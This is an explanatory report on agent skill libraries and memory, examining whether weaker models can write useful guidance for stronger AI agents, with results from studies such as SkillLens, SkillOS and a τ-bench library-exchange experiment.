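# Weaker models as curators of the experience that stronger AI agents inherit

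## What does it mean for one model to curate another's experience?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling a tool, reading the result and choosing its next action. Normally it retains nothing once the task ends. Its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, don't change, so an agent that took forty steps today to find its way around a badly labelled database will take as many again tomorrow. One remedy is to keep a written library of lessons from past tasks and give the agent the relevant ones when a new task begins. People still write these lessons in most deployments, according to *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the memory company Zep AI. But several research systems and some products give the job to a model, which can be less capable than the agent that reads the lessons.

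The executor is the agent that does the tasks and reads the stored guidance. The curator is the model that decides which experience to keep and writes, revises or deletes the guidance. One model is weaker than another if it scores lower on the same tasks when neither has stored guidance, so which model is weaker can depend on the kind of task. The question is what happens to a strong executor when a weaker curator has chosen and worded the experience it starts from.

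A model with fixed weights can still learn, because its output also depends on the text in its context window, which is everything the model reads before it answers. For example, adding the sentence "the price list is not sorted" to the context can change the next formula the model writes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, call this context adaptation. They list several advantages over changing the weights: people can read the text, new knowledge takes effect while the system is running, and different models can share it. Because the text can be shared, one model's notes can end up in another model's context.

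### One lesson, from failure to file

*SkillOS* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a small model, the curator, maintains a library S of skills for a separate, frozen executor. Each skill is a short written procedure with a note on when to use it. The executor acts on the task, its current observation and a few skills from S. The curator then reads the trajectory (the full record of the attempt, with every action and observation), a verdict on whether the attempt succeeded, and the related skills already in S. It issues a list of edits, c. The library becomes S′ = ApplyOps(S, c), and the next task starts from S′. The update doesn't change the executor's weights, so whatever the system learns has to be in S.

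An invented example shows where this can go wrong. Suppose a spreadsheet agent has to price an order. The product codes are on one sheet and the price list is on another, and the agent fills the price column with `=VLOOKUP(A2, Prices!A:B, 2)`. Without a fourth argument, VLOOKUP uses approximate matching, which requires a sorted list. This list is not sorted, so several rows get the price of a different product, and no error message appears.

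A checker then compares the order total with the invoice and marks the attempt a failure. The choice of checker matters because an agent judging its own sheet would see plausible prices and might well pass it. SkillOS relies on self-judged verdicts. Zep's service stores the outcome that the agent reports separately from the evidence for it, and grades the evidence as absent, self-reported or independent. Independent means that a tool, an authorised person or an outside system did the checking. Only an independently verified success can support a new skill, so the bad sheet yields no skill until the agent tries again, adds FALSE as the fourth argument and gets the total right. The service then keeps the failure as a contrast and counts the two attempts as one piece of evidence.

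Now the curator reads the trajectory. It can insert a skill, update one or delete one, and here it inserts this:

```
---
name: exact-match-lookup
description: Use when a formula looks up a value in another table.
---
1. Give VLOOKUP a fourth argument of FALSE, so that it returns exact matches only.
2. Compare three of the returned values with the table before finishing.
```

A SKILL.md file, a format that Ouyang and colleagues describe as widely adopted, begins with a header that gives the skill's name and describes when to use it. The instructions follow as ordinary text.

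A month later, the agent has to look up tax rates by income band. This requires an approximate match, so the skill misleads it. A competent curator would update the skill's description to cover codes and names and exclude bands. If the office later moves to XLOOKUP, which matches exactly by default, the skill is no longer needed and the curator can delete it.

The skills a curator writes reach the executor through a search step. SkillOS uses BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. The curator's wording therefore affects whether a skill is found, as well as how clear it is. If the next task mentions "prices" and "catalogue", and the skill contains neither word, the executor may never see it. Some systems first show the executor only each skill's name and one-line description, then let it choose which skills to open in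 full, so the wording of the description matters even more.

*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent skills, defines a skill more strictly as a tuple (C, π, T, R): a condition C under which it applies, a policy π that maps what the agent observes to what it does, a test T for whether the skill has finished, and an interface R through which agents and other programs can call it. In the file above, the description serves as C, the two numbered instructions as π and the name as a partial R, but the file has very little that serves as T. The definition helps distinguish skills from related concepts. VLOOKUP is a tool, the agent's list of steps for this one order is a plan, a note that the order came out wrong last Tuesday is an episodic memory, and the instructions for doing the task next time are the skill.

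### How skill libraries developed

In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built an agent that plays Minecraft and stores its skills as programs. GPT-4 writes a program, runs it and revises it using error messages. A second instance of GPT-4 judges whether the task is complete, and if it is, the agent adds the program to its library. Wang and colleagues also gave the finished library to AutoGPT, a different agent design. AutoGPT had failed all twelve of its attempts at four unfamiliar tasks without the library, and succeeded in four of twelve with it. This is early evidence that one agent design can use a library built by another, but both agents used GPT-4, so the experiment didn't test transfer between models of different strength.

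Agent Workflow Memory (2024) extracted reusable workflows from trajectories and, as Chalef and colleagues describe it, abstracted away each task's particular values. A year later Zhang and colleagues split the work among a generator, a reflector and a curator. The generator attempts the task, the reflector criticises the trajectory and extracts lessons, and the curator turns the lessons into short entries, which ordinary code then merges into a growing playbook. Each entry has counters for how often the generator marked it helpful or harmful. Their generator is an executor, and their reflector and curator divide the work that a single curator does in SkillOS. In December 2025, as Chalef and colleagues report, Anthropic released the Agent Skills format as an open standard, and in October 2026 it transferred the format to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's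 Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both load skills in this format, so a skill that one company's model wrote can go straight into the context of another's.

### Why the curator is often cheaper, and why its choices last

Most of a curator's cost comes from reading. Every attempt produces a trajectory, and the curator has to read it to find out whether it contains anything new, which many do not. A mirrored copy of the README for Codex's memory software, OpenAI's *Memories* (2026), describes a first phase that sends each eligible past session to a model for extraction, and it lists a valid run that produced nothing useful as one of the possible outcomes. It is hard to justify paying the best model's price for reading that often yields nothing new.

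Voyager already used a weaker model to help decide which of GPT-4's programs GPT-4 would see again. GPT-4 wrote the programs, but GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions that indexed them in the library and drafted the text of each search. Wang and colleagues give budget as their reason for using GPT-3.5 on standard language tasks.

Among current products, Hermes Agent comes closest to a documented example. Nous Research's *Curator*, the manual page for its skill-maintenance feature, explains how to run the review on a cheaper auxiliary model and uses a Gemini Flash model in the sample settings. By default, the review runs on the main chat model, and the step in which a model merges and rewrites skills is turned off, partly because it uses tokens on every run (a full sweep typically takes 50 to 100 API calls). The feature also reviews skills already in the library, whereas the curator in SkillOS reads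 trajectories. For Codex, OpenAI's *Memories* lists separate settings for the model that extracts memories from each session and the model that consolidates them, without describing either as smaller. For memories that come from the user's screen, OpenAI's *Chronicle* lists the default Codex model as the fallback if the user has not configured another. Nous Research thus documents a cheaper curator as an option and Codex's settings permit one, but neither company's documentation makes it the default.

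A curator's decisions can outlast the executor they were made for. OpenAI's *Белешке о издању* (2026), the Serbian edition of the company's release notes, gives August 31, 2026 as the date on which Codex drops GPT-5.4 and its mini version for users who sign in with ChatGPT, and recommends two GPT-5.6 models in their place. Codex keeps its memories as files on the user's own machine, so changing the model need not affect them. A curator's decisions to leave something out can last too. Zep's service removes failed attempts from the pool of evidence after one compilation run. A verified success that no skill cites is considered again, then removed if it still goes unused. A better curator next year could reword every skill in the library, but it would have to go back to the raw logs, if they still exist, to recover a lesson that nobody wrote down.

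### Who had the experience, who judged it, and who wrote it down

Different models can hold these three jobs, and results about one job are easy to mistake for results about another.

| System | Had the experience | Judged it | Wrote it down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voyager (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-4 | A second instance of GPT-4 | GPT-4 (programs), GPT-3.5 (descriptions) |
| Agentic Context Engineering (Zhang and colleagues) | DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1, using feedback from execution | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
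| SkillOS (Ouyang and colleagues) | A frozen executor, for example Qwen3-8B | Self-judged verdict, then the curator | A Qwen3-8B curator, trained for the job |
| Zep Agent Skills, main tests (Chalef and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5.5 | The benchmarks' checkers, then an unnamed model | Unnamed models |

Zhang and colleagues deliberately used the same model for every role. Otherwise, a strong reflector or curator could have passed its own knowledge to a weak generator, and the gain would have looked like learning from experience. Similar caution applies to the Zep tests, where skills raised the pass rates of three executors by 4.5 to 18.8 points. A model stronger than any of them had already attempted the same tasks, and most of the gain came on tasks that model had solved. The tests are therefore mainly evidence about inheriting a strong model's experience. They don't show how a weak curator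 would have done, because the paper does not name the models that wrote the skills.

Judging means deciding both whether the attempt succeeded and whether the lesson is worth keeping. The spreadsheet agent's success can be checked against an invoice total, but there is no such simple check for whether a lesson is worth keeping.

### Good lessons dropped, bad lessons kept

A curator makes an error of omission when it drops a good lesson, and an error of commission when it keeps a bad one. If the curator leaves the VLOOKUP lesson out of the library, the executor scores at its no-memory baseline, which is its score on the same tasks without stored guidance. If the curator keeps a wrong lesson, the executor can fall below that baseline, which is called negative transfer.

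Real cases are less clear-cut. Zhang and colleagues followed a memory method on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated applications, in which a model rewrote the entire store of guidance at every step. At step 60, the store held 18,282 tokens (word fragments) and accuracy was 66.7%. After the next rewrite, it held 122 tokens and accuracy was 57.1%. Omitting lessons should only have returned the agent to 63.7%, its accuracy without any guidance. It scored 6.6 points lower, so presumably something in the remaining 122 tokens did harm, unless the gap is noise, since it comes from a single step in a single case study.

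Leaving out an exception also makes a skill wrong, not just incomplete. The VLOOKUP skill was harmful only because its description left out tax bands. Chalef and colleagues report a similar case, in which two variants of one AppWorld task used opposite rules, "liked and downloaded" in one and "liked or downloaded" in the other. The compiler kept only one rule, and in two of the configurations they tested, executors with skills did worse on that scenario than executors without them.

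Bad lessons do at least leave tracks. Zep's service ranks each skill by a search weight

w = (k · n/(n+1) + s) / (k + t)

where n is the number of separate attempts that support the skill (an attempt and its retries count once), t is the number of later uses with a verified result, s is how many of those succeeded, and k sets how much the original evidence counts. A skill with one supporting attempt starts at 1/2. With k at 4, a value chosen here for illustration, three verified failures in a row bring it down to 2/7, or about 0.29, and the search ranks it lower. A lesson that nobody wrote down has no w and no uses, and no failure will ever point back to it. Hermes Agent protects a related group, the skills that exist but that no agent has used yet. It gives them a grace period before archiving, and the archive is recoverable.

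### Guidance and training data

Some of the best evidence on weak judges of material for stronger models comes from quality classifiers, small models that score documents so that developers can drop the low scorers from a larger model's training data. The parallel with curators is only partial, because training data and run-time guidance affect a model in different ways. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes internal memory, which includes the weights, from external memory, which includes text records that the agent retrieves. A training document is one of a great many that each change the weights slightly, and deleting it afterwards does not undo its effect. A skill does not change the weights and affects the executor only when the executor reads it. In Zep's service, deleting a source trajectory immediately makes every skill that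 cites it unavailable.

The same kind of experience can be given to a model as text or trained into its weights. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text environment, Chalef and colleagues compiled skills from Qwen3-8B's own runs and gave them back to the same model. Its success rate rose from 42.8% to 75.4% with a weak starting prompt, and from 74.6% to 82.8% with a strong one. They compare this with a method that fine-tunes the weights on the model's own runs, which raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 62.9% to 76.6% in that method's own paper. The starting points differ, Chalef and colleagues had to rebuild the test set-up from that paper's text, and Zep sells the service they tested, so the results don't show which method is better, but they do suggest that text alone can produce gains of a similar size.

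For a weak curator, the most important difference between training filters and skill libraries is probably how much error each can tolerate. One bad document among millions usually has little effect on the trained model. But an executor may read only three or five skills before a task and treat each as an instruction, so a single wrong one can decide the outcome. An error rate that is harmless in a training filter might therefore be ruinous in a library. A filter also only accepts or rejects text that somebody else wrote, so a weak model's success at filtering is evidence of its judgement but hardly any evidence of how well it writes.

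## Does a weaker model write worse guidance?

Measuring how well a model writes guidance requires holding the experience fixed. If a weak model both attempts the tasks and writes up the lessons, a bad skill may come from bad attempts or bad writing, and the final score doesn't show which. A cleaner test is to have several models each write a skill from the same trajectories, then have the same executor work from each skill. Huang, Xu and colleagues ran this test in *SkillLens* (May 2026) with five writers, six executors and five kinds of task. A writer here does only part of a curator's job, since it writes one skill from a pool of trajectories and never has to maintain it.

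### Same trajectories, different writers

The five domains are household tasks (ALFWorld), spreadsheet editing (SpreadsheetBench), repairs to real software (SWE-bench-Verified), questions that need web search (SEAL-0) and calls to external functions (BFCL-v4). An executor first attempts one set of tasks over several rounds, and its successes and failures form its experience pool. Each of the five writers receives that pool and writes a skill from it. The same executor then attempts a separate set of test tasks with each skill. When GPT-5.4 is the executor, every skill it uses is therefore based on its own attempts, whichever model wrote the skill.

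The extraction procedure is deliberately simple. The writer reads one trajectory at a time, along with the benchmark's verdict, so it doesn't have to work out whether the attempt succeeded. It notes up to three things worth repeating from a success, or up to three mistakes to avoid from a failure, each in two to four sentences. It then merges these notes in batches of ten, combining duplicates and dropping vague ones, until it has a single list, which it turns into one skill of at most 3,000 characters. The skill goes into the executor's system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before a task), with a remark that following it is optional. The procedure has no search step, nobody tries the skill out before the test, and the writer never revises it.

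For a writer w, an executor x and a domain d, the gain is

Δ(w, x, d) = (score of x in d with w's skill) − (score of x in d without a skill)

The second term is the no-memory baseline, so a negative Δ is negative transfer. Both scores are averages over three evaluation runs. Huang and colleagues then average the gains in two directions:

EE(w, d) = (1/6) · Σₓ Δ(w, x, d)

TE(x, d) = (1/5) · Σ_w Δ(w, x, d)

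Extraction efficacy (EE) rates a writer by the average gain its skills give the six executors. In each domain, the writer produces a separate skill from each executor's pool, so a high EE means that it wrote useful summaries of six different agents' work. Target evolvability (TE) rates an executor by its average gain from the five skills written from its own work.

### GPT-5.4 and its five ghostwriters

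SpreadsheetBench gives the most striking row in the results. GPT-5.4 scored 37.17% without a skill, the best unaided score of the six executors. This is what happened when it worked from each writer's account of its own attempts:

| Writer | Writer's own unaided score | Gain for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's score with the skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.00 | +14.66 | 51.83 |
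| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.83 | +14.00 | 51.17 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.33 | +9.00 | 46.17 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 23.83 | +6.33 | 43.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.17 | +4.33 | 41.50 |

The five gains average 9.66 points, which is GPT-5.4's TE in this domain. The other four writers were all worse at spreadsheets than GPT-5.4, yet each wrote a more useful skill for it than it wrote for itself. Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model that solved only a quarter of the tasks unaided, wrote the most useful skill.

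The two skills at the ends of the table give some idea why. Flash-Lite's skill includes a specific warning that formulas Python writes into a workbook aren't calculated in the test environment, so the agent should compute the values itself and write those. GPT-5.4's skill is mostly general advice, such as settling what the task requires before writing code. An agent could follow this sensible advice and still leave a column of uncalculated formulas.

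GPT-5.4 also wrote poor guidance for the other executors in this domain. It had the lowest EE of the five, at 1.67 points, and Flash-Lite had the highest, at 5.86.

### Good agents are often poor writers

Of the 150 combinations of writer, executor and domain, about 75% gained and 25% lost. The 37 losses were concentrated in ALFWorld, which had 14, and SEAL-0, which had 10. None of the other three domains had more than five.

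An agent's unaided score was a poor guide to how well it wrote skills for other agents. In three of the five domains, the model with the highest unaided score was the worst writer: GPT-5.4 on spreadsheets, Gemini 3.1 Pro on SEAL-0 and Qwen3.5-35B on BFCL-v4. Gemini 3.1 Pro's skills for SEAL-0 lowered the executors' scores by 0.12 points on average, while those from Flash-Lite, which answered only 14.93% of the questions unaided, raised them by 2.95 points. The margin on BFCL-v4 was narrow, with an EE of 1.84 for Qwen3.5-35B and 1.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On ALFWorld, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro was both the best agent and the best writer.

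The two light commercial models, Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 mini, have the highest average EE as writers across the five domains, at 3.1 points each (own calculation from the published table). GPT-5.4 averages 2.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.8 and Qwen3.5-35B 1.3. The two best writers and the worst one are all fairly weak agents, so a recommendation to use a small model is of little use unless it names the model.

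### When the reader is stronger than the writer

Those averages mix strong and weak executors, but a company that gives its note-keeping to a cheap model usually has a strong model reading the notes. The study doesn't compare light and strong writers for strong executors, so this report calculates the comparison from the study's table. The figures below average each writer's gains over the five domains for the two strongest executors, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

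| Writer | Mean gain for GPT-5.4 | Mean gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mean for both | Losses in ten cells |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 6.1 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.3 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.2 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 4 |

The mean gain was about 3.0 points with the three lighter writers and about 3.1 with the two strong ones. Losses occurred in 7 of 30 cells with a lighter writer (23%) and 3 of 20 with a strong one (15%). However, Qwen3.5-35B accounts for four of the lighter group's seven losses, and with so few cells, one or two more losses among the strong writers would close the gap.

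The grouping into lighter and strong models doesn't hold on BFCL-v4, where GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.5-35B both beat GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro when all four worked unaided. Without that domain, the lighter writers' mean gain is 2.9 points, with losses in 6 of 24 cells, and the strong writers' is 3.5 points, with losses in 2 of 16. This fairer comparison favours the strong writers by 0.6 of a point. But the choice of model within a class mattered far more than the choice of class, since the two strong writers differ by 3.4 points over the same four domains (5.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8 for GPT-5.4).

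The most practical comparison may be with an agent that writes its own notes, as many systems do by default. GPT-5.4 gained 4.0 points from its own notes, 5.2 from GPT-5.4 mini's and 6.1 from Flash-Lite's. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 1.3 points from its own and 2.1 from Flash-Lite's.

Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) found a similarly small effect in *MIND-Skill*. They kept Qwen3.5-122B as the executor and had either the same model or GPT-5.4 write the skills, using four extraction methods on AppWorld and a function-calling benchmark. With plain one-pass extraction, the executor averaged 51.0 with its own skills and 51.7 with GPT-5.4's, against 42.8 with no skills. The other three methods gave differences of 0.2 to 1.5 points, and in one of them Qwen's skills scored higher. This suggests that once a writer is good enough, a better one adds little. However, the stronger model here, presumably GPT-5.4,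 wrote for a weaker reader, so the result doesn't bear directly on a strong agent reading a weak model's notes.

### How weak is too weak?

SkillLens uses Qwen3.5-9B as an executor but not as a writer. Huang and colleagues excluded it from writing because it could not follow the extraction format. The format requires structured lists at the first two stages and tool calls that save the finished skill at the last, so a model that keeps breaking it leaves the executor with nothing to read. Following the format is therefore a minimum requirement for a writer, but the exclusion doesn't show whether Qwen3.5-9B had recognised a useful lesson in the trajectories.

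Other procedures get usable skills out of models of this size or smaller. In *WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B each developed their own skills, which raised their average performance across five benchmarks by 12.3% and 17.5%, respectively. One agent keeps a running wiki of failure patterns and fixes, and a second proposes a single change to a single skill. The system keeps the change only if it raises the score on a validation set. Otherwise it goes back to the previous version, so a writer that is often wrong can still make progress.

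The method in *SkillOpt* (2026) has a similar gate, which by default accepts an edit only if it raises the score on held-out tasks. *SkillOpt* reports that a writer matched to the executor "recovers much of the gain" available from a stronger writer. The floor that excluded Qwen3.5-9B therefore depends partly on the procedure. But a gate needs tasks with known answers, which ordinary office work may not provide.

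A small model can still benefit from guidance written by a larger one. Qwen3.5-9B reached 70.2% on ALFWorld with a skill developed by a 27B Qwen model, compared with 63.4% using its own. Tang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that finding a good skill and carrying one out are distinct abilities. But the 27B model also supplied its own trajectories, so part of the difference may come from better experience rather than better writing.

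### What the plain design leaves out

The SkillLens result is probably most secure for the job given to the models writing the guidance, which was easier because they didn't have to work out how to solve the tasks. When GPT-5.4 was the executor, Flash-Lite read GPT-5.4's trajectories, labelled as successes or failures, and only had to describe what the stronger agent had done and where it had gone wrong. If Flash-Lite had also attempted the tasks, the pool would have contained fewer solutions, and the study's separate tests of experience pools suggest that this matters.

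The writers also produced only one skill per domain, and the executor always received it. So the design doesn't test whether a weak model can word a skill so that a search finds it among several hundred others, or detect when a new lesson contradicts an old one.

A gap of half a point between two writers' averages is weak evidence that one of them writes better. SpreadsheetBench scores in the table move in steps of one six-hundredth, which fits 200 test tasks run three times, so a one-point gain is six more successes in 600 attempts. The largest gaps are much larger than that, and a statistical test on this benchmark found a detectable effect of the writer for five of the six executors it covered. But the three runs repeat only the evaluation, not the writing, and the writers sampled their text at a temperature of 1, which leaves a good deal to chance. Flash-Lite might produce a noticeably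 better or worse skill from the same trajectories if it tried again.

The ranking of writers may also depend on the software around the executor. The main SpreadsheetBench experiment ran the agents through a simple script. A smaller check used two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, with four executors and three of the writers. GPT-5.4, the worst writer in the main experiment, was the best of the three here, with an average gain of 2.0 points. Guidance from Qwen3.5-35B produced no average gain, and guidance from GPT-5.4 mini lowered scores by an average of 0.9 points. Most of mini's loss came from a 5.5-point drop for GPT-5.4 in Codex, and the scores appear to come from single runs. Even so, the light writer's advantage disappeared in the setting closest to how people use agents at work.

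### Studies in which the stronger curator won

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Program-Aided Patchable Skill Evolution*, had three models each develop skills for spreadsheet work, some with small programs attached, and then tested every model with each set. All three did best with the skills from Qwen3.7-Plus. That model averaged 66.3 with its own skills and 62.9 with those of either of the other two, against 45.2 without any. The weaker models' skills thus gave it about 84% of the gain it got from its own. That is a large share, but the 3.4-point shortfall is larger than the SkillLens averages would suggest.

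Each model developed its skills from its own attempts, so the comparison varies both the writer and the experience. It is also questionable which model is stronger. Wang and colleagues describe Qwen3.7-Plus as the stronger model, but Gemma 4 31B had the higher unaided average (48.9 against 45.2). If Gemma counts as the strong executor, the evidence in favor of a strong curator looks mixed. Gemma gained 10.3 points from its own skills and 6.3 from those of Qwen3.6-27B, by far the weakest agent of the three, but it gained the most, 11.8, from those of Qwen3.7-Plus.

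The sharper conflict is with SkillOS (Ouyang et al.). The paper reports that a Gemini 2.5 Pro executor gained 4.3 points on ALFWorld with an untrained 8-billion-parameter curator and 12.9 points when Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the curator.

Several differences could reconcile this with SkillLens. The SkillOS curator has to maintain a growing, searchable library using only the executor's own verdicts, which gives a weak model more chances to go wrong than summarising labelled trajectories does. The gap between the curators is also wider in SkillOS, since an untrained 8B model is close in size to the one that could not manage the SkillLens format at all. The choice of benchmark may also explain some of it, because the two studies don't disagree very much on ALFWorld. That is the one domain where the best agent in SkillLens was also the best writer, and GPT-5.4 gained 7.5 points there from Gemini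 3.1 Pro's skill, against 5.0 from Flash-Lite's.

The fit between curator and executor may also affect the quality of guidance. With a small Qwen executor, the SkillOS ranking reversed, and the untrained 8B curator did slightly better than Gemini. *EASE* (Xiong and Tan, 2026) trained a separate curator with each of several executors, then tested every combination, and each curator did best with the executor it had trained with. This fit seems to come from feedback on how a particular executor uses its skills. Using the same model in both roles does not replace that feedback, as GPT-5.4's poor notes to itself on spreadsheets show.

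The effect of a weaker writer may also depend on the form of the notes, with adequate results for one kind and much worse results for another, even when both draw on the same trajectory. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) describes a small experiment that held the trajectory and the answering model fixed and replaced a Llama writer with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The score measures how well the answering model can recover from what its memory kept. When the writer had to summarise, the stronger model raised this score on arithmetic problems from 0.38 to 0.88, because it kept individual figures that the weaker one had dropped. When the writer had to extract separate facts, the stronger model lowered the score on arithmetic from 0.25 to 0.12 but raised it on logic problems from 0.25 to 0.46. The stronger extractor also put more invented numbers into each memory, an average of 32.4 against 25.6. With only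 24 cases per condition, the fall on arithmetic amounts to about three cases, while the gain from better summaries amounts to about twelve.

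## What can a stronger agent learn from a weaker agent's experience?

Flash-Lite could write a good spreadsheet skill for GPT-5.4 partly because it was reading GPT-5.4's own attempts. A shared library often won't contain the stronger agent's attempts. A company that sends routine requests to a cheap, weaker agent and difficult ones to an expensive, stronger agent will collect most of its trajectories from the weaker one. The stronger agent will then read lessons from work that the weaker one did, often badly. Its results should be compared with its own no-memory baseline, since it outperforms the weaker agent even without the lessons.

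### Two agents exchange libraries

In *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026), two models built libraries separately and then read each other's. The weaker was Mistral Large, whose weights anyone can download, and the stronger was Claude Sonnet 5. Both worked on 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank, from the benchmark τ-bench. Another model plays the customer, and an attempt succeeds if the bank's database ends up in the correct state. The agent starts without the bank's rules and must find them by searching about 700 policy documents. Sonnet succeeded in about 25% of its unaided attempts and Mistral in about 6%.

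Each model first built a library of rules from its own four attempts at each task. After each attempt, it was told whether it had succeeded and, if it had failed, was shown the verified sequence of actions. It then had to write a rule of the form "WHEN the customer is in this situation, THEN take these actions". After a failure, it had to copy the correct actions word for word, and the software rejected any rule that left out a critical value, such as a product name. The model's own contribution was therefore mostly the description of the situation and the search phrase under which a later agent would find the rule.

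Tablan and colleagues then froze both libraries and gave each model the other's, again for four attempts per task.

| | Sonnet reads Mistral's library | Mistral reads Sonnet's library |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate without a library | 0.248 | 0.064 |
| Success rate while building its own library | 0.397 | 0.170 |
| Success rate with the other model's library | 0.314 | 0.289 |
| Tasks it never solved without a library | 57 | 84 |
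| Of these, tasks the other model solved while building its library | 7 | 49 |
| Successful attempts on those tasks | 9 of 28 (32%) | 61 of 196 (31%) |

Sonnet, the stronger model, did learn something from the weaker one. Its success rate rose by 6.6 points (95% interval 1.8 to 11.9), or about 26 more successes in 388 attempts. But it gained more than twice as much from its own corrected attempts. The real gap is probably wider, because Sonnet's rate of 0.397 with its own lessons is an average over four rounds, and it had no lessons at the start of the first. In the fourth round it solved 48 of the 97 tasks, a rate of 0.495. Mistral, by contrast, did better with Sonnet's library than with its own.

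### Few lessons or poor lessons?

Mistral, the weaker agent, gained 3.4 times as much from the exchange as Sonnet did. Tablan and colleagues suggest that this is because Sonnet's lessons covered more of the problems its reader needed help with, rather than because each lesson worked better. For each reader, they looked at the tasks that it had never solved alone but that the writer had solved at least once while learning. The two agents' lessons worked about equally well on these tasks, with success in 31% of attempts in one direction and 32% in the other, but there were 49 such tasks for Mistral and only 7 for Sonnet.

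With only seven tasks, the interval for Sonnet's 32% success rate runs from 5% to 62.5%, and a single task supplied four of its nine successes. Some of those successes would have happened without any library, because Sonnet will fail four times in a row about two-thirds of the time on a task it solves one time in ten. The published results for each task give a rough idea of how much luck to allow for. When Sonnet began building its own library, it succeeded on the first attempt at 4 of the 57 tasks it had never solved before, or 7%. That is well below 32%, so Mistral's lessons probably helped on the seven tasks.

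The same results raise a harder problem for the idea of equal quality. A task counts as "covered" only if the writer solved it, even if its library contains a lesson about it. Mistral received the correct actions after every failure and had to save a rule based on them, so its library should also contain lessons about the other 50 tasks that Sonnet had never solved. With Mistral's library, Sonnet succeeded in 14 of 200 attempts at those tasks, which is again 7% and no better than luck. Sonnet solved 25 of the 50 at least once while building its own library from the same kind of corrections, compared with 10 when it read Mistral's.

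At least some of the apparently narrow coverage may therefore be due to poor writing. Mistral had access to the right actions, but it may have described the situation too vaguely or chosen a search phrase that Sonnet never used. Another possible explanation is that Sonnet's own rules fit the way its conversations tend to go. In either case, the equal rates hold only for lessons that had already worked at least once for the agent that wrote them.

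But a model can sometimes write a useful lesson that it can't use itself. On three tasks, Sonnet failed every attempt in every condition, yet Mistral succeeded in 10 of 12 attempts when it read Sonnet's library.

The study also ran each condition only once, and its researchers work at The Memory Company, whose product, Spark, stored the lessons. The models used the libraries on the same 97 tasks that had produced them. The customer's wording varied between conversations but the correct actions stayed the same, so this setup tests whether lessons help when a situation recurs, not whether they carry over to new kinds of task.

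Most importantly for weak curators, the corrections were always right. When Mistral built a library using only the verdict on each attempt, it could record what to avoid after a failure, but not what to do instead. It solved 5 of its 84 previously unsolved tasks with that library, compared with 22 when it had corrections. Tablan and colleagues didn't give Sonnet the verdict-only library, so the 6.6-point gain measures only how much a weak agent's experience helped a strong agent after a perfect source had corrected it. A weak model judging its own attempts would supply less information, and some of it would be wrong.

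### What failures can teach

Without corrections, a weak agent's record on hard tasks consists mostly of failures. In two further SkillLens experiments, Huang and colleagues tested what a writer can extract from such a record. In one, GPT-5.4 mini wrote skills from five pools in which 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the trajectories were successes. The pools with no successes produced the worst skills overall, but the best mix depended on the task. Pools with more successes worked better for spreadsheet work and software repair, while pools of mostly failures worked best for the household tasks in ALFWorld, probably because a failed attempt there shows which actions the environment rejects and where an agent gets stuck.

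The other experiment changed which agent's experience the skill writer read. GPT-5.4 mini wrote one spreadsheet skill from GPT-5.4's attempts and another from those of Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest agent on these tasks. All six executors then tried both skills. The skill from GPT-5.4's attempts raised every executor's score, by 1.8 to 9.5 points, while the skill from Qwen's attempts lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2.0 points.

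That second skill had raised Qwen3.5-9B's own score by 3.2 points in the main experiment. Perhaps it contained warnings about mistakes that GPT-5.4 rarely makes, or a workaround for a limitation that GPT-5.4 doesn't have. But Qwen3.5-9B solved under 14% of the test tasks unaided, so its pool presumably also held far fewer successes than the other pool. The experiment doesn't show whether a weak agent's successes are less useful than a strong agent's, or whether there were just too few of them. It also used only one skill from each pool, so chance variation in how the skills were written could account for a loss of two points.

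Stronger agents can gain a lot from a memory of a weaker agent's failures. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built the memory of a system called Recuris from a mid-sized model's failures on 16 customer-service tasks at a simulated shop. When they gave this memory, unchanged, to stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 58.3% to 76.1% on the shop tasks, and Claude Opus 5 rose from 72.4% to 87.9%. On a set of airline tasks with a separate memory, Opus 5 scored 89.5% without the memory and gained only 1.0 point with it, which is within the noise.

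This result may differ from the poor results of all-failure pools because a separate agent, not the mid-sized model, diagnosed each failure and wrote the changes to the memory. The method also tests changes on other tasks before accepting them. The diagnosing agent had a detailed record of what the memory had supplied at each step. Yu and colleagues tested the value of this kind of record by planting a fault in one of three parts of the memory and asking a model to find it. The model named the right part 13% of the time when given only the final outcome, 37% with the ordinary trajectory, and 65% with the detailed record. Always giving the same answer would have scored 33%.

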